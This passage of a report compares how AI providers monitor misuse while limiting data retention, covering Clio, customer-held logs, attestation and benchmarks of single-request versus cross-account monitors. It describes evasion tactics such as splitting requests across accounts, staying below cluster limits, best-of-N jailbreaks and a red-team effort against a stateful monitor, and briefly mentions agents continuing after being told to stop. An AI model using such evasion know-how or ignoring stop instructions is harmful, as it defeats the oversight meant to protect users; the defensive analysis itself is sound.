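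OpenAI also has a project closer to Clio's search for the unexpected, but it looks for misbehavior by the AI rather than by users. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can examine users' responses to find misbehavior that nobody anticipated.

Microsoft's *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 37.5 million chats with the Copilot assistant from January to September 2025. Software first removed personal details, and no researcher read a chat. Classifiers gave each chat a topic from a list of 30 and an intent from a list of 11. From these labels, the researchers found that health was the leading topic on phones at every hour of the day, but neither list has an entry for fraud or any other misuse. The rental advertisements would probably count as "Business and Industry" and "Creating Text or Images",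 along with thousands of honest ones. Like OpenAI, Microsoft excluded business accounts.

Google has gone furthest in protecting privacy. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system for Recorder, the app that records and transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones. If a user has agreed to share data, the phone encrypts some transcripts and uploads them to hardware that Google's staff cannot look inside. A model there sorts the transcripts by topic, and the system releases only the totals for each topic, with noise added. Google cannot trace a total back to a user, which makes the system safer for users than Clio but also means Google cannot use it to find accounts to ban.

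Google researchers have also built a system closer to Clio, called Urania. In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) object that Clio's privacy depends on a model following instructions to leave out private details, which is hard to guarantee and may change as models do. In Urania, the model that writes a group's summary never sees the chats. It gets only keywords that many users share, chosen with a mathematical limit on any one person's influence. As the researchers tightened that limit, they got fewer and less precise groups. This loss matters more to a safety team than to a study of what people cook or code, because a new kind of abuse usually starts with a few people and unusual words.

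### Opening the tool to outside researchers

Until 2026, only Anthropic staff could query Clio. That spring the company let three outside groups run studies with it: a language technology lab at Stanford, a psychology lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic (2026) reported the results in August.

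The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted, and Claude answered each one for every conversation. The researchers received only group descriptions and the share of chats in each group, not the chats themselves, and Anthropic's staff checked every description first. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that staff altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of groups in each study. They kept most descriptions of misuse but removed those that explained how users had evaded the safeguards. Anthropic could object if a write-up exposed users' private information or the company's confidential information, could help people break its rules, or was inaccurate, but it had no other say over what the researchers published. It also had an outside team try to identify users from the results before release.

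The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work in over half of the conversations, most often when they wanted professional guidance, such as on law or finance. For a safety team, the study's practical lessons are more interesting than its findings.

A badly worded question can produce false alarms. If a researcher asks Claude to name the problem in every conversation, it will find one in each, however trivial. Anthropic warns that Claude's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". Claude can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". This is partly deliberate, because Anthropic's instructions to Claude slightly favor titles that clearly describe harm, so that staff don't miss it. Adding up such groups would overstate the amount of abuse.

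Errors are also hard to catch when nobody may look at the chats. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models. Some questions that worked there gave misleading groups on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative writing. Anthropic's staff normally avoid this by rewording a question many times over several weeks. Anthropic also cautions against applying the 2024 accuracy figures to questions about Claude's behavior or a user's feelings, since the researchers had tested accuracy only on topics.

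When a study in the pilot found groups of chats that broke Anthropic's rules, the company passed the grouped data to its Safeguards team. This use is defensible, but a user whose chat went into an academic study may not expect it to inform enforcement as well.

### What grouped summaries miss

Clio starts from raw chats, so the chats must exist for at least a short time. Anthropic sampled conversations from eight days in October 2024 for its general study and from three weeks for its comparison of languages. In principle a provider could keep much less. Claude first summarizes each chat separately, so the provider could run that step as soon as a chat ended, delete the text, and group the summaries later.

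If the provider kept only the summaries and deleted the chats, staff could not search old chats for something new, and an investigator who found a suspicious group could not read the chats before banning the accounts in it. The provider would also still have a store of records. Two sentences on what each person asked, linked to an account, would reveal less than the full text, but a court could still demand them and a thief could steal them. To avoid that risk, the provider would have to cut the link to the account, and then it could not ban anyone.

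Business traffic is a larger gap in the evidence. Anthropic excluded its Team, Enterprise and API customers from both the published study and the 2026 pilot. It runs the safety version on some API traffic but does not publish the results. It also leaves out certain customers, such as trusted organizations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. The law firm's contracts could therefore pass through a safety run if the firm had accepted the default 30-day log, but probably not under ZDR. The criminals who attacked a French retail chain used a stolen AI key, so some of the most serious misuse happens in the traffic where outsiders know least about how Clio performs.

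Business requests may also be harder to group usefully. A company's tool sends nearly the same instructions thousands of times from a single account. A research run would drop a group of these requests, however large, because it came from too few accounts. A safety run would keep the group but show it as one customer, even though thousands of people may be using the tool.

Attackers can also try to keep coordinated activity too small to form its own group. Anthropic keeps its number of groups secret because knowing it would help them work out that limit. But someone who spread a campaign thinly enough, or split it between Claude and a rival's model, might stay below the limit without knowing what it is. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio can't prove that a kind of abuse is absent.

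They also say plainly that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. The safety version keeps small groups, which helps, but k-means can still hide one dangerous chat in a group of harmless ones, as with the man looking for his former partner. A classifier that scores each conversation separately has a much better chance of noticing him. OpenAI's abuse detection flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account for its violent content eight months before the shooting, while a summary of what thousands of people had in common would probably have hidden it.

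## Automated checks on data the provider's staff cannot read

A classifier can flag the man looking for his former partner without anyone at the provider opening his chat. The fourth position extends this from one chat to weeks of them. Someone stores the conversations, and the provider's software searches them for patterns. The provider's employees cannot read the text, and only a warning reaches a person. People hold this view because they accept that some attacks become visible only across many requests, and that a company with a readable store of prompts may have to hand it over.

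Banks and other companies that handle people's confidential information pushed hard for automated checks on data the provider's staff cannot read. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, spent months working on such checks with Anthropic. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they had to settle who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each answered these questions differently.

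### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Suppose the law firm with the contract tool has zero data retention (ZDR) and adds Private Safety Processing. It must first set up storage that it controls, according to OpenAI's developer guide. When the tool sends a contract to the model, OpenAI still runs its existing ZDR checks, which judge each request separately. The prompt and response stay on the firm's infrastructure, and OpenAI's automated systems can examine them there together with related requests.

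OpenAI wants to detect people who keep probing its safeguards, accounts that act together, threats disguised as routine research, and AI agents that continue after someone has told them to stop. The firm would want to know about such an agent at least as much as OpenAI would.

When the software finds a risk, it sends the firm a full alert and sends OpenAI only a safety signal, which gives the category and severity of the suspected misuse. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The firm can investigate in its own records, and can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text if it wants to appeal, explain itself or help with an investigation.

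The appeal is the weakest part of this design. A law firm defending a client accused of forging invoices might trigger a "fraud, high severity" signal. OpenAI's staff cannot read the file to see that the work is legitimate. The firm can clear itself only by disclosing the file, which it may not be free to do without the client's consent. Sharing is voluntary, but a firm that refuses may lose its account.

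This matters because even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. If OpenAI monitored 100,000 business accounts and attackers controlled 10 of them, a detector that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of other accounts would produce 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. About one alert in twelve would be real, and OpenAI's staff could not tell which from the category and severity alone.

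OpenAI would also need to know that the text a customer sends in an appeal is what the customer originally typed. A fairly simple cryptographic check could confirm this. When the request is made, the provider would compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one letter of the text changes, and keep only that. The customer would keep the text and a random number mixed into the hash to stop the provider from testing guesses about the text. In an appeal, the customer would reveal both, and the provider would recompute the hash and compare it with the stored one. OpenAI's announcement does not describe a check of this kind.

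OpenAI said in August that it was also developing a version in which OpenAI itself would store the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Its employees would have no copy of the keys. OpenAI's promise covers only what its staff can see, because its software would still have to decrypt the text with the customer's key to search it for signs of a cyberattack.

Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI can impose on a customer for a particular model, appears to protect less. In its developer guide, OpenAI doesn't say that the customer holds the keys, and it allows human review where the law requires it. That exception suggests that OpenAI can decrypt the logs when a law or a court compels it, since otherwise an order to OpenAI would produce only scrambled text. OpenAI leaves the details to its technical white paper, where the most important thing for a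 customer moved to this arrangement to check is who can decrypt the logs.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In Anthropic's system, the customer also keeps the record in its own cloud account, under its own access rules and audit logs. Anthropic runs automated checks over a rolling window of this traffic but does not give the window's length in its announcement. The checks look for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen customer credentials.

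A detection produces what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The customer's security team fetches it from storage or through an API, and can feed it into its existing software for collecting security alerts. The team then looks up the conversations in its own logs. If the customer is a bank, the person reading them is therefore an employee who already has clearance to see the bank's documents.

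Checks on single requests can miss misuse that spans several sessions. Pogorelec describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A request from one of those agents might look like routine administration. The reused credentials link the sessions, but a system can detect the link only if it checks more than one session.

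Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can review the content, and Anthropic does not use it to train models or classifiers. This makes the classifiers' mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic says that human reviewers add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under this system the customer's staff do that work, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention them reporting the results. A classifier that keeps flagging legitimate security tests at one bank could therefore keep making the same mistake at every other bank.

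Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. Based on that description, if a company turned on only the storage option, Anthropic's reviewers could still read its data.

Anthropic says none of these choices changes how the model behaves, what it costs or how many requests a customer can send. They do remove some features. Anthropic says its batch service refuses new jobs under this arrangement, so the law firm could not send a thousand contracts overnight. This is arguably better than older ZDR agreements, under which Anthropic accepts the batch and stores it for 29 days. On Covered Models, a customer that encrypts with its own key also loses structured outputs, which force the model to answer in a fixed format. Anthropic's service for running AI agents, which stores transcripts, is also unavailable. Some other features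 that store data may still work, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its system to block them.

Anthropic makes an exception to zero data retention (ZDR) for flagged content, which it may keep for up to two years, and it classes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a form of ZDR. If the exception applies there, Anthropic could hold the flagged conversations, which are the most sensitive and which it built the system to leave with the customer. Pogorelec, however, reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has reached the customer's storage. The exception may be left over from the older agreements, but a customer should ask Anthropic to exclude it in the contract.

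Anthropic's *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026) announces that the system opened to eligible businesses on November 23, after a private beta with Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe. Businesses can use it through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google Cloud, and Microsoft will follow. For customers of Amazon Bedrock and of the Claude models that Google manages, the cloud company runs the checks and the data never leaves that company's environment. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but customers pay their cloud company to store and move the data.

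The temporary zero data retention (ZDR) that AWS offers on Fable 5 and 5.1 ends on December 31, 2026. If a Bedrock customer has not set up its own storage by then, its prompts could be stored in the 30-day log it had been trying to avoid.

### Google's logs and its shingles

Google has applied a similar idea to one model so far, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Its 30-day logs stay inside the customer's cloud environment, and Google's staff do not read them if the customer has a master agreement. But the customer rents that environment from Google, which runs the computers, so Google gives up less control than Anthropic does when Wells Fargo keeps the logs in its own account under its own keys.

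Google also turns the text into "anonymized shingles", presumably short pieces that overlap like the tiles on a roof. With pieces three words long, "send the deposit before viewing the flat" becomes five shingles:

- send the deposit
- the deposit before
- deposit before viewing
- before viewing the
- viewing the flat

To compare two texts, a program calculates their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles across both. If a fraudster changes "send" to "pay", the two versions share four shingles out of six, a similarity of 0.67, and the program can identify one as a copy. If he writes "transfer the money first and visit later", the two versions share none. Shingles are therefore good at catching lightly edited copies, such as the hundreds of variations in a best-of-N jailbreak, but poor at catching paraphrases. Clio's embeddings,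 which group texts by meaning, handle paraphrases better.

Systems that use shingles usually replace each one with a hash, and keep only a sample of the hashes to save space. Google has not given the details that determine how anonymous the result is. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word shingles. A modern graphics card can compute more than ten billion simple hashes a second, so someone with the list of hashes could try every possible shingle in under two minutes. The overlaps would then help them put the shingles back in order, because "the deposit before" can only follow a shingle that ends in "the deposit". Adding a secret key to the hash would stop anyone without the key from guessing this way, though Google would presumably have it. Keeping only a few shingles from each prompt would limit how much of the text anyone could recover.

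If Google compared shingles across customers, it could detect the same unusual passage from two companies without storing the passage in readable form. Such matching is difficult when each customer's data is stored separately. It could expose an attacker who works through several stolen accounts, but it could also reveal that two companies are working from the same confidential document.

| Design | Where the content sits | What reads it | Who gets the alert | State in December 2026 |
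|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's automated systems | Customer gets the full alert; OpenAI gets category and severity | Previewed in August; now in the developer guide |
| Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's cloud account, under its own keys if it chooses | Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud company's | Customer, without prompts or responses | Public beta since November 23 |
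| Google: Google Frontier Models | Customer's environment on Google Cloud | Google's automated systems | Google, with no human review under a master agreement | Applies to one model |

### Hardware that can prove what it is running

Encryption has long protected data stored on a disk or crossing a network. Kerner (2026) points out in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that this protection disappears when a model processes a prompt, because the text then sits unencrypted in the computer's memory. Anyone who controls the machine could in principle read it there, whatever the company's rules.

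A trusted execution environment closes most of this gap. The processor sets aside an area of memory and encrypts it with keys that stay inside the chip. Programs in that area can work on the text, but neither the operating system nor the machine's administrator can read it. Engineers call this approach confidential computing.

The customer also needs to know which program is in there, since a hidden program could be copying everything out. Remote attestation answers this in a few steps:

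1. When the protected area starts, the chip computes a hash of the software loaded into it.
2. The customer's computer sends a random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
3. The chip signs the hash and the number with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software the customer approved.
5. If they match, it releases the key that unlocks the data.

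In a monitoring system, this would let customers check the provider's promise that its staff cannot read their data. The law firm's key would decrypt its contracts only for the exact version of the software that the firm, or someone it trusts, had examined.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses confidential computing in Model Vault, a service that runs its models for businesses. Cohere says neither it nor the cloud company can see the data. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish the code that runs the service so outside auditors can check that the code does not log or leak anything. Google uses protected hardware to count topics in transcripts from its Recorder app. Neither system searches conversations for attackers.

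OpenAI's announcement and developer guide describe customer-controlled storage and encryption, but don't mention trusted execution environments or attestation. Anthropic's announcement and data retention documentation also describe a system that relies on the customer's storage, keys and audit logs. OpenAI is interested in such hardware protections, though. Tetali, who leads its Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also lists unsolved problems with such systems, including appeals, software updates and incident handling.

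The hardware itself can also be attacked. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secrets from Intel's and AMD's protected areas, including keys used for attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server, which chip makers exclude from the threats the technology defends against. That exclusion is reasonable when the concern is a remote hacker, but a customer who wants protection from the provider itself has more reason to worry, because the provider or its cloud company has the servers.

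### Who decides what the software looks for

A promise that staff cannot see the data is much weaker than a promise that software cannot read it. In all three designs, the provider's or the cloud company's software reads everything, and what it reports depends on its instructions.

The narrow safety signal helps with part of this problem by limiting how much information can get out. If OpenAI used 20 categories and five levels of severity, there would be 100 possible signals, so each one could carry fewer than seven bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). That is too little to leak the text of a contract, but even one bit can be enough to cause harm. If someone redefined a category to flag any conversation that mentioned a planned merger or an abortion, the signal would reveal the customer's secret without containing any customer content.

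A customer therefore needs some assurance about the detection rules, but publishing them would show attackers what to avoid. A provider could address this by splitting the software in two. It would publish the outer program, which reads the text and releases only a category and a severity from a fixed list, and keep the classifier inside it secret. Attestation would prove that the outer program was running, and an independent auditor could examine the classifier under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would still have to judge whether the classifier flags only what the published categories describe.

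Much of the benefit of automated checks comes from being able to change them. When a provider learns of a new jailbreak, it can search the stored conversations for earlier uses. But this also brings back one of the defining features of a surveillance archive, because the provider can search for things nobody had in mind when the customer sent the text. Under attestation, any update changes the software's hash, so the customer's key would stop working until the customer approved the new version. Customers could therefore veto changes, but approving them would be a nuisance if the provider updated its classifiers every few days, and most customers would probably approve the updates automatically. A public record of every version, which auditors could inspect afterwards, might be a better check than approval by thousands of customers.

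A government could also order a provider to change the rules, for example by adding a search term, and forbid it to tell customers. Customer control of storage and keys would not prevent this, because the provider's software already has permission to read the data. Attestation would at least make the change visible.

A provider's label doesn't guarantee that its staff can't read the data, either. AWS describes Bedrock as having "zero operator access", which suggests that no AWS employee can access the data, but AWS staff may review flagged Fable traffic.

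### When the customer is the attacker

Sending the alert to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. Criminals used one stolen AI key for about three weeks in the attacks that included the one on the French retail chain. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the alert would have gone to the key's owner, who could have canceled the key the same day. The design also suits a bank whose employee is misusing the model, as long as that employee is not on the team that receives the alerts.

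Alerting only the customer company works badly when that company is the attacker. A front company set up to run cyberattacks would receive a notice that its attacks looked suspicious, and this might help it learn which of its methods the software detects. OpenAI's system is better suited to such a customer because OpenAI receives its own signal and can act on it without the company's cooperation.

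Anthropic also chooses which organizations are eligible, and its real-time classifiers can still block a dangerous request. A quarter of the Fortune 100 helped develop the system, and those companies are unlikely to be fronts. But Anthropic also wants to support other companies' products that serve eligible customers, and the more firms it admits, the more it depends on its vetting. Vetting also leaves out small, unknown businesses, which have as much right to confidentiality as a large bank.

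A dishonest customer could also tamper with the evidence. The logs sit in its own account, so it might delete the incriminating ones before the monitor reads them. A provider could keep a hash of each record to detect when one was missing or altered. Anthropic calls the material it writes to customers' storage Sealed Safety Data, a name that suggests some protection of this sort. Detecting a deletion would not restore the record, so the provider would have to treat a missing record as suspicious in itself.

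Even honest customers may not respond to alerts. A large bank has people watching for security alerts at all hours, but a law firm may have only one IT manager, who could be on holiday. If someone at the provider reviews flags, that person will still see alerts the customer misses.

### Can a court demand logs the customer holds?

In US civil cases, a party must hand over relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", which includes files in the law firm's own storage. Legal privilege would protect some of those files, but most companies have no such protection. For a business that previously had zero data retention (ZDR), these systems create records that didn't exist before. It could lose a trade-secret case because of its engineers' stored prompts, and might then wish it had used a weaker model and kept nothing.

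This arrangement keeps the provider from holding everyone's text in one place. The publishers suing OpenAI obtained 20 million chats with a demand to one company, and the people who wrote them had no chance to object. If hundreds of businesses held the records, a litigant would have to pursue each one, and each would know about the demand and could fight it.

A litigant might still demand the files from OpenAI. Federal courts in New York, where the publishers' case is being heard, have interpreted "control" of a document to include the practical ability to obtain it. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI has that ability because its software reads the customer's files. OpenAI could reply that no employee can retrieve them and that its contract allows only safety checks. The outcome would probably depend on the contract and on how easily OpenAI could change the software to export text. OpenAI does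 hold the safety signals, so a court could order it to reveal that its software had flagged a particular company for fraud.

Police could go to the cloud company that stores a business's files. Since 2017, the US Justice Department has advised prosecutors to ask the business first where practical. Prosecutors can set this advice aside, so encryption keys that the cloud company cannot use are a stronger protection.

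The customer is often not the person who wrote the prompts. According to The Stack, businesses using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards store the data under their own retention policies. An employer could keep for years what Anthropic would have deleted after 30 days, and read it in a dispute with an employee. Anthropic says that businesses have long monitored for insider risk and now want help monitoring AI agents, but the same logs also record what employees typed. If a company builds a public chatbot on Claude, that company would also store its users' chats. Anthropic's staff cannot read those chats, but whether the users gain any privacy depends on a company whose terms they may never have read.

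### Why consumers are harder to cover

None of this applies to personal accounts. Axios reported that Private Safety Processing does not extend to ChatGPT's consumer plans, and The Next Web confirmed that data settings for Free, Plus, Go and Pro users are unchanged. Anthropic also built its system for businesses.

Some of the obstacles are practical. A bank already has a cloud account, encryption keys and engineers to manage them, while most people have a phone and a password they sometimes forget. A user who lost the only key to years of chats would lose the chats too. The provider could store the encrypted text and let the phone hold the key, as some messaging apps do for backups, but features that search old chats or carry memories from one to the next would have to run where the provider could not read the chats. Apple has shown that part of this is possible. Its Private Cloud Compute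 handles some AI requests from iPhones on servers, after the iPhone verifies that they are running software Apple has published for inspection. The servers keep nothing after the request, though, so there is no history to check for patterns of misuse.

The harder problem is where to send the alert. When the customer is a business, the alert can go to its security team rather than to the person who typed the prompt. A private individual is both the customer and the suspect, so alerting the customer would warn the suspect. The provider would have to receive the signal itself, as in OpenAI's design, and act on it without reading the chat. It would also have to do this on a much larger scale, for strangers with no negotiated contract. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in half a year. To appeal, a wrongly banned user would have to disclose the conversation the system was meant to keep private.

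Some cases also need a human reader. OpenAI could not tell from a signal labeled "violence, high severity" whether a user was writing a thriller or planning an attack, and the police could do little with it. A consumer system would need a rule for opening a conversation when someone's life may be at risk. The rule could require the provider to have two people approve each opening, record it in a log the provider cannot alter, and tell the user afterwards. The provider could then no longer claim that staff cannot read the text, but there would be a record of each time they did.

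## How much must be remembered to catch misuse spread over many requests

All four positions depend on an assumption about how much history a detector needs. Supporters of retention think it needs the text of many past requests, while supporters of zero data retention (ZDR) think it doesn't. For one common kind of misuse, a simple calculation suggests that a single number per account would be enough.

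### The running score

Suppose that 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an abuser, such as someone running a rental fraud, and that an abuser is three times as likely as an ordinary user to send a certain kind of request, such as one for an advertisement that demands a deposit before any viewing. The odds that an account belongs to an abuser start at 1 to 99,999. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, each request of this kind multiplies those odds by three.

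After one request, the chance that the account belongs to an abuser is about 0.003%, too low for any sensible provider to act on. After ten, the odds have grown by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and are now 59,049 to 99,999, a chance of about 37%. An eleventh request raises the chance to 64%.

The provider can work this out without keeping the ten requests. When a request arrives, a classifier estimates how much more likely an abuser is to send it than an ordinary user, and the provider updates the account's score and deletes the text. In practice, the score would be the logarithm of the odds that the account belongs to an abuser, so the provider could add instead of multiply. It would start at -11.5, gain 1.1 with each suspicious request, and pass zero (even odds) on the eleventh. At four bytes each, scores for a billion accounts would fit on a cheap memory stick.

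Ordinary requests have to lower the score, or every heavy user would eventually look like an abuser. If suspicious requests make up 3% of an abuser's requests and 1% of everyone else's, then an account with ten among its first hundred requests has about a 9% chance of being abusive. An account with ten among its first thousand is far less likely to be abusive than it was at the start, because 1% is the rate for ordinary users.

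The multiplication also assumes independence, meaning that each request is fresh evidence once we know whether the sender is an abuser. Real requests often break this assumption. A letting agent with ten flats might ask for ten advertisements in a row, all with the same deposit clause from the office template. The last nine add almost no evidence to the first, so the true chance of abuse is still about 0.003%, but the score puts it at 37%. To avoid this error, the provider would have to recognize that the requests resemble one another, which it can't do if it keeps only the score.

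Dependence can also hide abuse. Axios quoted an example of separate questions about a software weakness and remote access. Each question is only mildly suspicious, so the score barely rises. Together they are much stronger evidence, especially if they concern the same company, but the system can detect this only if it has kept some record of the first question's topic.

Small errors in the classifier's estimates also compound. If the classifier estimates that an abuser is three times as likely as an ordinary user to send a suspicious request, but the true ratio is two, then after ten such requests the chance that the sender is an abuser is about 1% instead of 37%.

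No form of memory helps unless the provider can tell which requests come from the same actor, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026). Their suggested remedies include payment records and more reliable links between accounts. These would reduce users' anonymity even if the provider never stored a prompt.

### Six things a provider could keep

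Between a score and the full text there are several intermediate kinds of record. The table ranks them roughly from least to most revealing.

| What the provider keeps | What it can detect | What a leak would reveal | Can the provider search the past for an attack discovered later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Repeated suspicious requests from one account | Whom the provider suspected, and how strongly | No |
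| Label, such as "property advertisement" | Known combinations of request types | The broad subjects a person asked about | Only if the attack fits an existing label |
| Short summary | Combinations that nobody listed in advance | What the person wanted, in plain words | Partly, if the summary kept the relevant detail |
| Hashed text fragments | Copies and lightly edited versions of a text | Any wording that a thief can guess and check | Yes, for text that reappears almost word for word |
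| Embedding | Requests with similar meaning | The topic, and sometimes much of the wording | Yes, but with some false matches |
| Full text | Anything a later classifier or reader can recognize | Everything | Yes |

Suppose that in one month the rental fraudster asks for the advertisement, a reply reassuring a tenant who wants to see the flat first, and a receipt for the deposit. If abusers are three times as likely as other users to make each request, the score reaches only 0.03%. The labels would be "property advertisement", "customer message" and "receipt", which would also fit an honest landlord's requests. Short summaries would probably expose the fraud, because one would mention persuading a tenant to pay before viewing. The full text would add the address, so an investigator could check whether the flat exists.

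The middle rows are hard to rank. A thief could read the summaries at once but would have to work to recover anything from hashes or embeddings, which is sometimes possible. A thief can test guesses against a list of hashes, as with Google's shingles, and researchers have rebuilt short passages almost word for word from some models' embeddings. An embedding of a few hundred numbers could not reproduce the law firm's forty-page contract, though it might reveal that the contract concerned a merger.

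Stored scores are no use for finding past misuse that the classifier missed. Suppose a provider learns in December that a jailbreak prompt has worked since October. The old scores would not help find the accounts that used it, because they came from the classifier that missed the prompt. If the provider had kept hashed fragments of requests, it could hash the jailbreak and find those accounts without having kept any readable text. Embeddings would also catch reworded versions, along with some similar but innocent requests. But if the provider learned of a new kind of fraud from a victim's complaint and had no sample prompt, it would need summaries or text to search.

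A provider could keep different kinds of records for different periods, such as text for a few days, hashes for a few months and scores for a year.

### Detection within one conversation

Most published tests compare a monitor that judges one request at a time with one that also sees earlier requests. The shortest history they test is a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts. In more than a thousand of these, a user gives an AI agent a series of harmless-looking requests that add up to a harmful task, such as stealing passwords. One monitor read only the agent's latest message, and another read everything up to that point. When each could flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts, the first caught 78% of the harmful ones and the second 96%.

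The researchers also report AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor would have an AUC of 1. Using the full history raised AUC from 0.90 to 0.96.

A provider may be able to get this improvement without storing anything. In many business tools, the customer's program resends the earlier turns of a conversation with each new request, because the model needs them to answer. A check under ZDR can read that history while the request is in progress and then discard it.

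However, the 10% false alarm rate in this test is far too high for real traffic, where harmful conversations are rare. In a million conversations, either monitor could flag up to 100,000 harmless ones.

The full-history monitor also tended to raise its first flag too soon. Pramod and colleagues checked whether each monitor's first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. The full-history monitor's flag did so in only 17% of harmful transcripts, compared with 33% for the monitor that read one message and 50% for the best design they tried. Nearly all the mistimed flags were early, often raised on preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves.

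In another test, the agent refused at the first harmful step. Monitors instructed to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts with most of the models tested. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because no harm followed. A safety team might disagree, since a refused request can still be evidence of what the user wanted. Either way, a flag could lead a provider to keep the user's text longer.

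These results come from artificial conversations in which a single model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated the output of every tool. Real traffic is probably messier.

### Detection across one user's history

Connecting a user's separate conversations requires storage. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested whether a small amount of storage would be enough. They simulated users with 10 to 400 past prompts. The harmful users' prompts included fragments of dangerous questions that leading models refuse to answer when asked whole.

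One model scored each prompt separately, the system kept only each user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, and a second model read those together to judge the user. When a fairly large model, Llama-3-70B, did the judging, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86. With a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Stored prompts therefore seem to help most when the model reading them can work out how they fit together. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so the gain may now be larger.

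Which prompts the system kept also mattered. A simpler version that kept a user's most recent prompts worked well when about half of the user's prompts were harmful, but did worse when harmful prompts were rarer and newer prompts pushed them out. Keeping the most suspicious prompts was more reliable, though false alarms still rose considerably as the share of harmful prompts fell.

Thirty chosen prompts out of as many as 400 were enough for a clear improvement, which is evidence against storing everything. But keeping the most suspicious prompts creates its own privacy problem. An honest user's 30 might include a question about overdoses, a message about a violent partner and a murder scene from a novel. A store of these would be much smaller than a full log, but more damaging per prompt, and it would cover everyone by default. These figures count prompts, not days. For someone who sends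 20 prompts a day, 400 would be about three weeks of use.

### Detection across accounts

Some campaigns use several accounts, so a record of each user's history is not enough. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed a monitor that compares requests from different accounts as they arrive. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor scores the new request for suspicion.
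2. A program turns the request into an embedding and assigns it to a cluster of similar past requests, whoever sent them.
3. The cluster keeps the text of its most suspicious requests and their scores.
4. If the new request is suspicious enough, or the cluster's highest scores add up to enough, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

The last step is slow, but few requests reach it, and about 99% of traffic sees almost no extra delay.

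The researchers hid simulated cyberattack campaigns in harmless transcripts, mostly of coding and web-browsing agents. They compared their monitor with one that judged each agent's context separately.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each context separately | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
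| 100 | Each context separately | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking also reduced refusals of harmless conversations. To catch 85% of campaigns at the busier level, the linked monitor refused 4.3% of these conversations, while the ordinary one refused 9%. The linked monitor also caught campaigns up to about 30% earlier.

Real abuse is probably much rarer than 1 conversation in 100, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. A provider with millions of business conversations a day could not refuse 1.47% of the harmless ones, so it would have to make the monitor far less sensitive.

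Six people who fully understood how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it, making more than 100,000 attempts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then leveled off, so a longer transcript could not replace information from other sessions. Looking across sessions also helped with ordinary jailbreaks, because the same person's attempts tended to resemble one another.

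In the exercise, ambiguous requests that stayed in a cluster for too long caused a high rate of false alarms. The researchers responded by removing duplicates and showing the language model only the most suspicious items. Deleting old material can therefore make a detector more accurate and also protect privacy.

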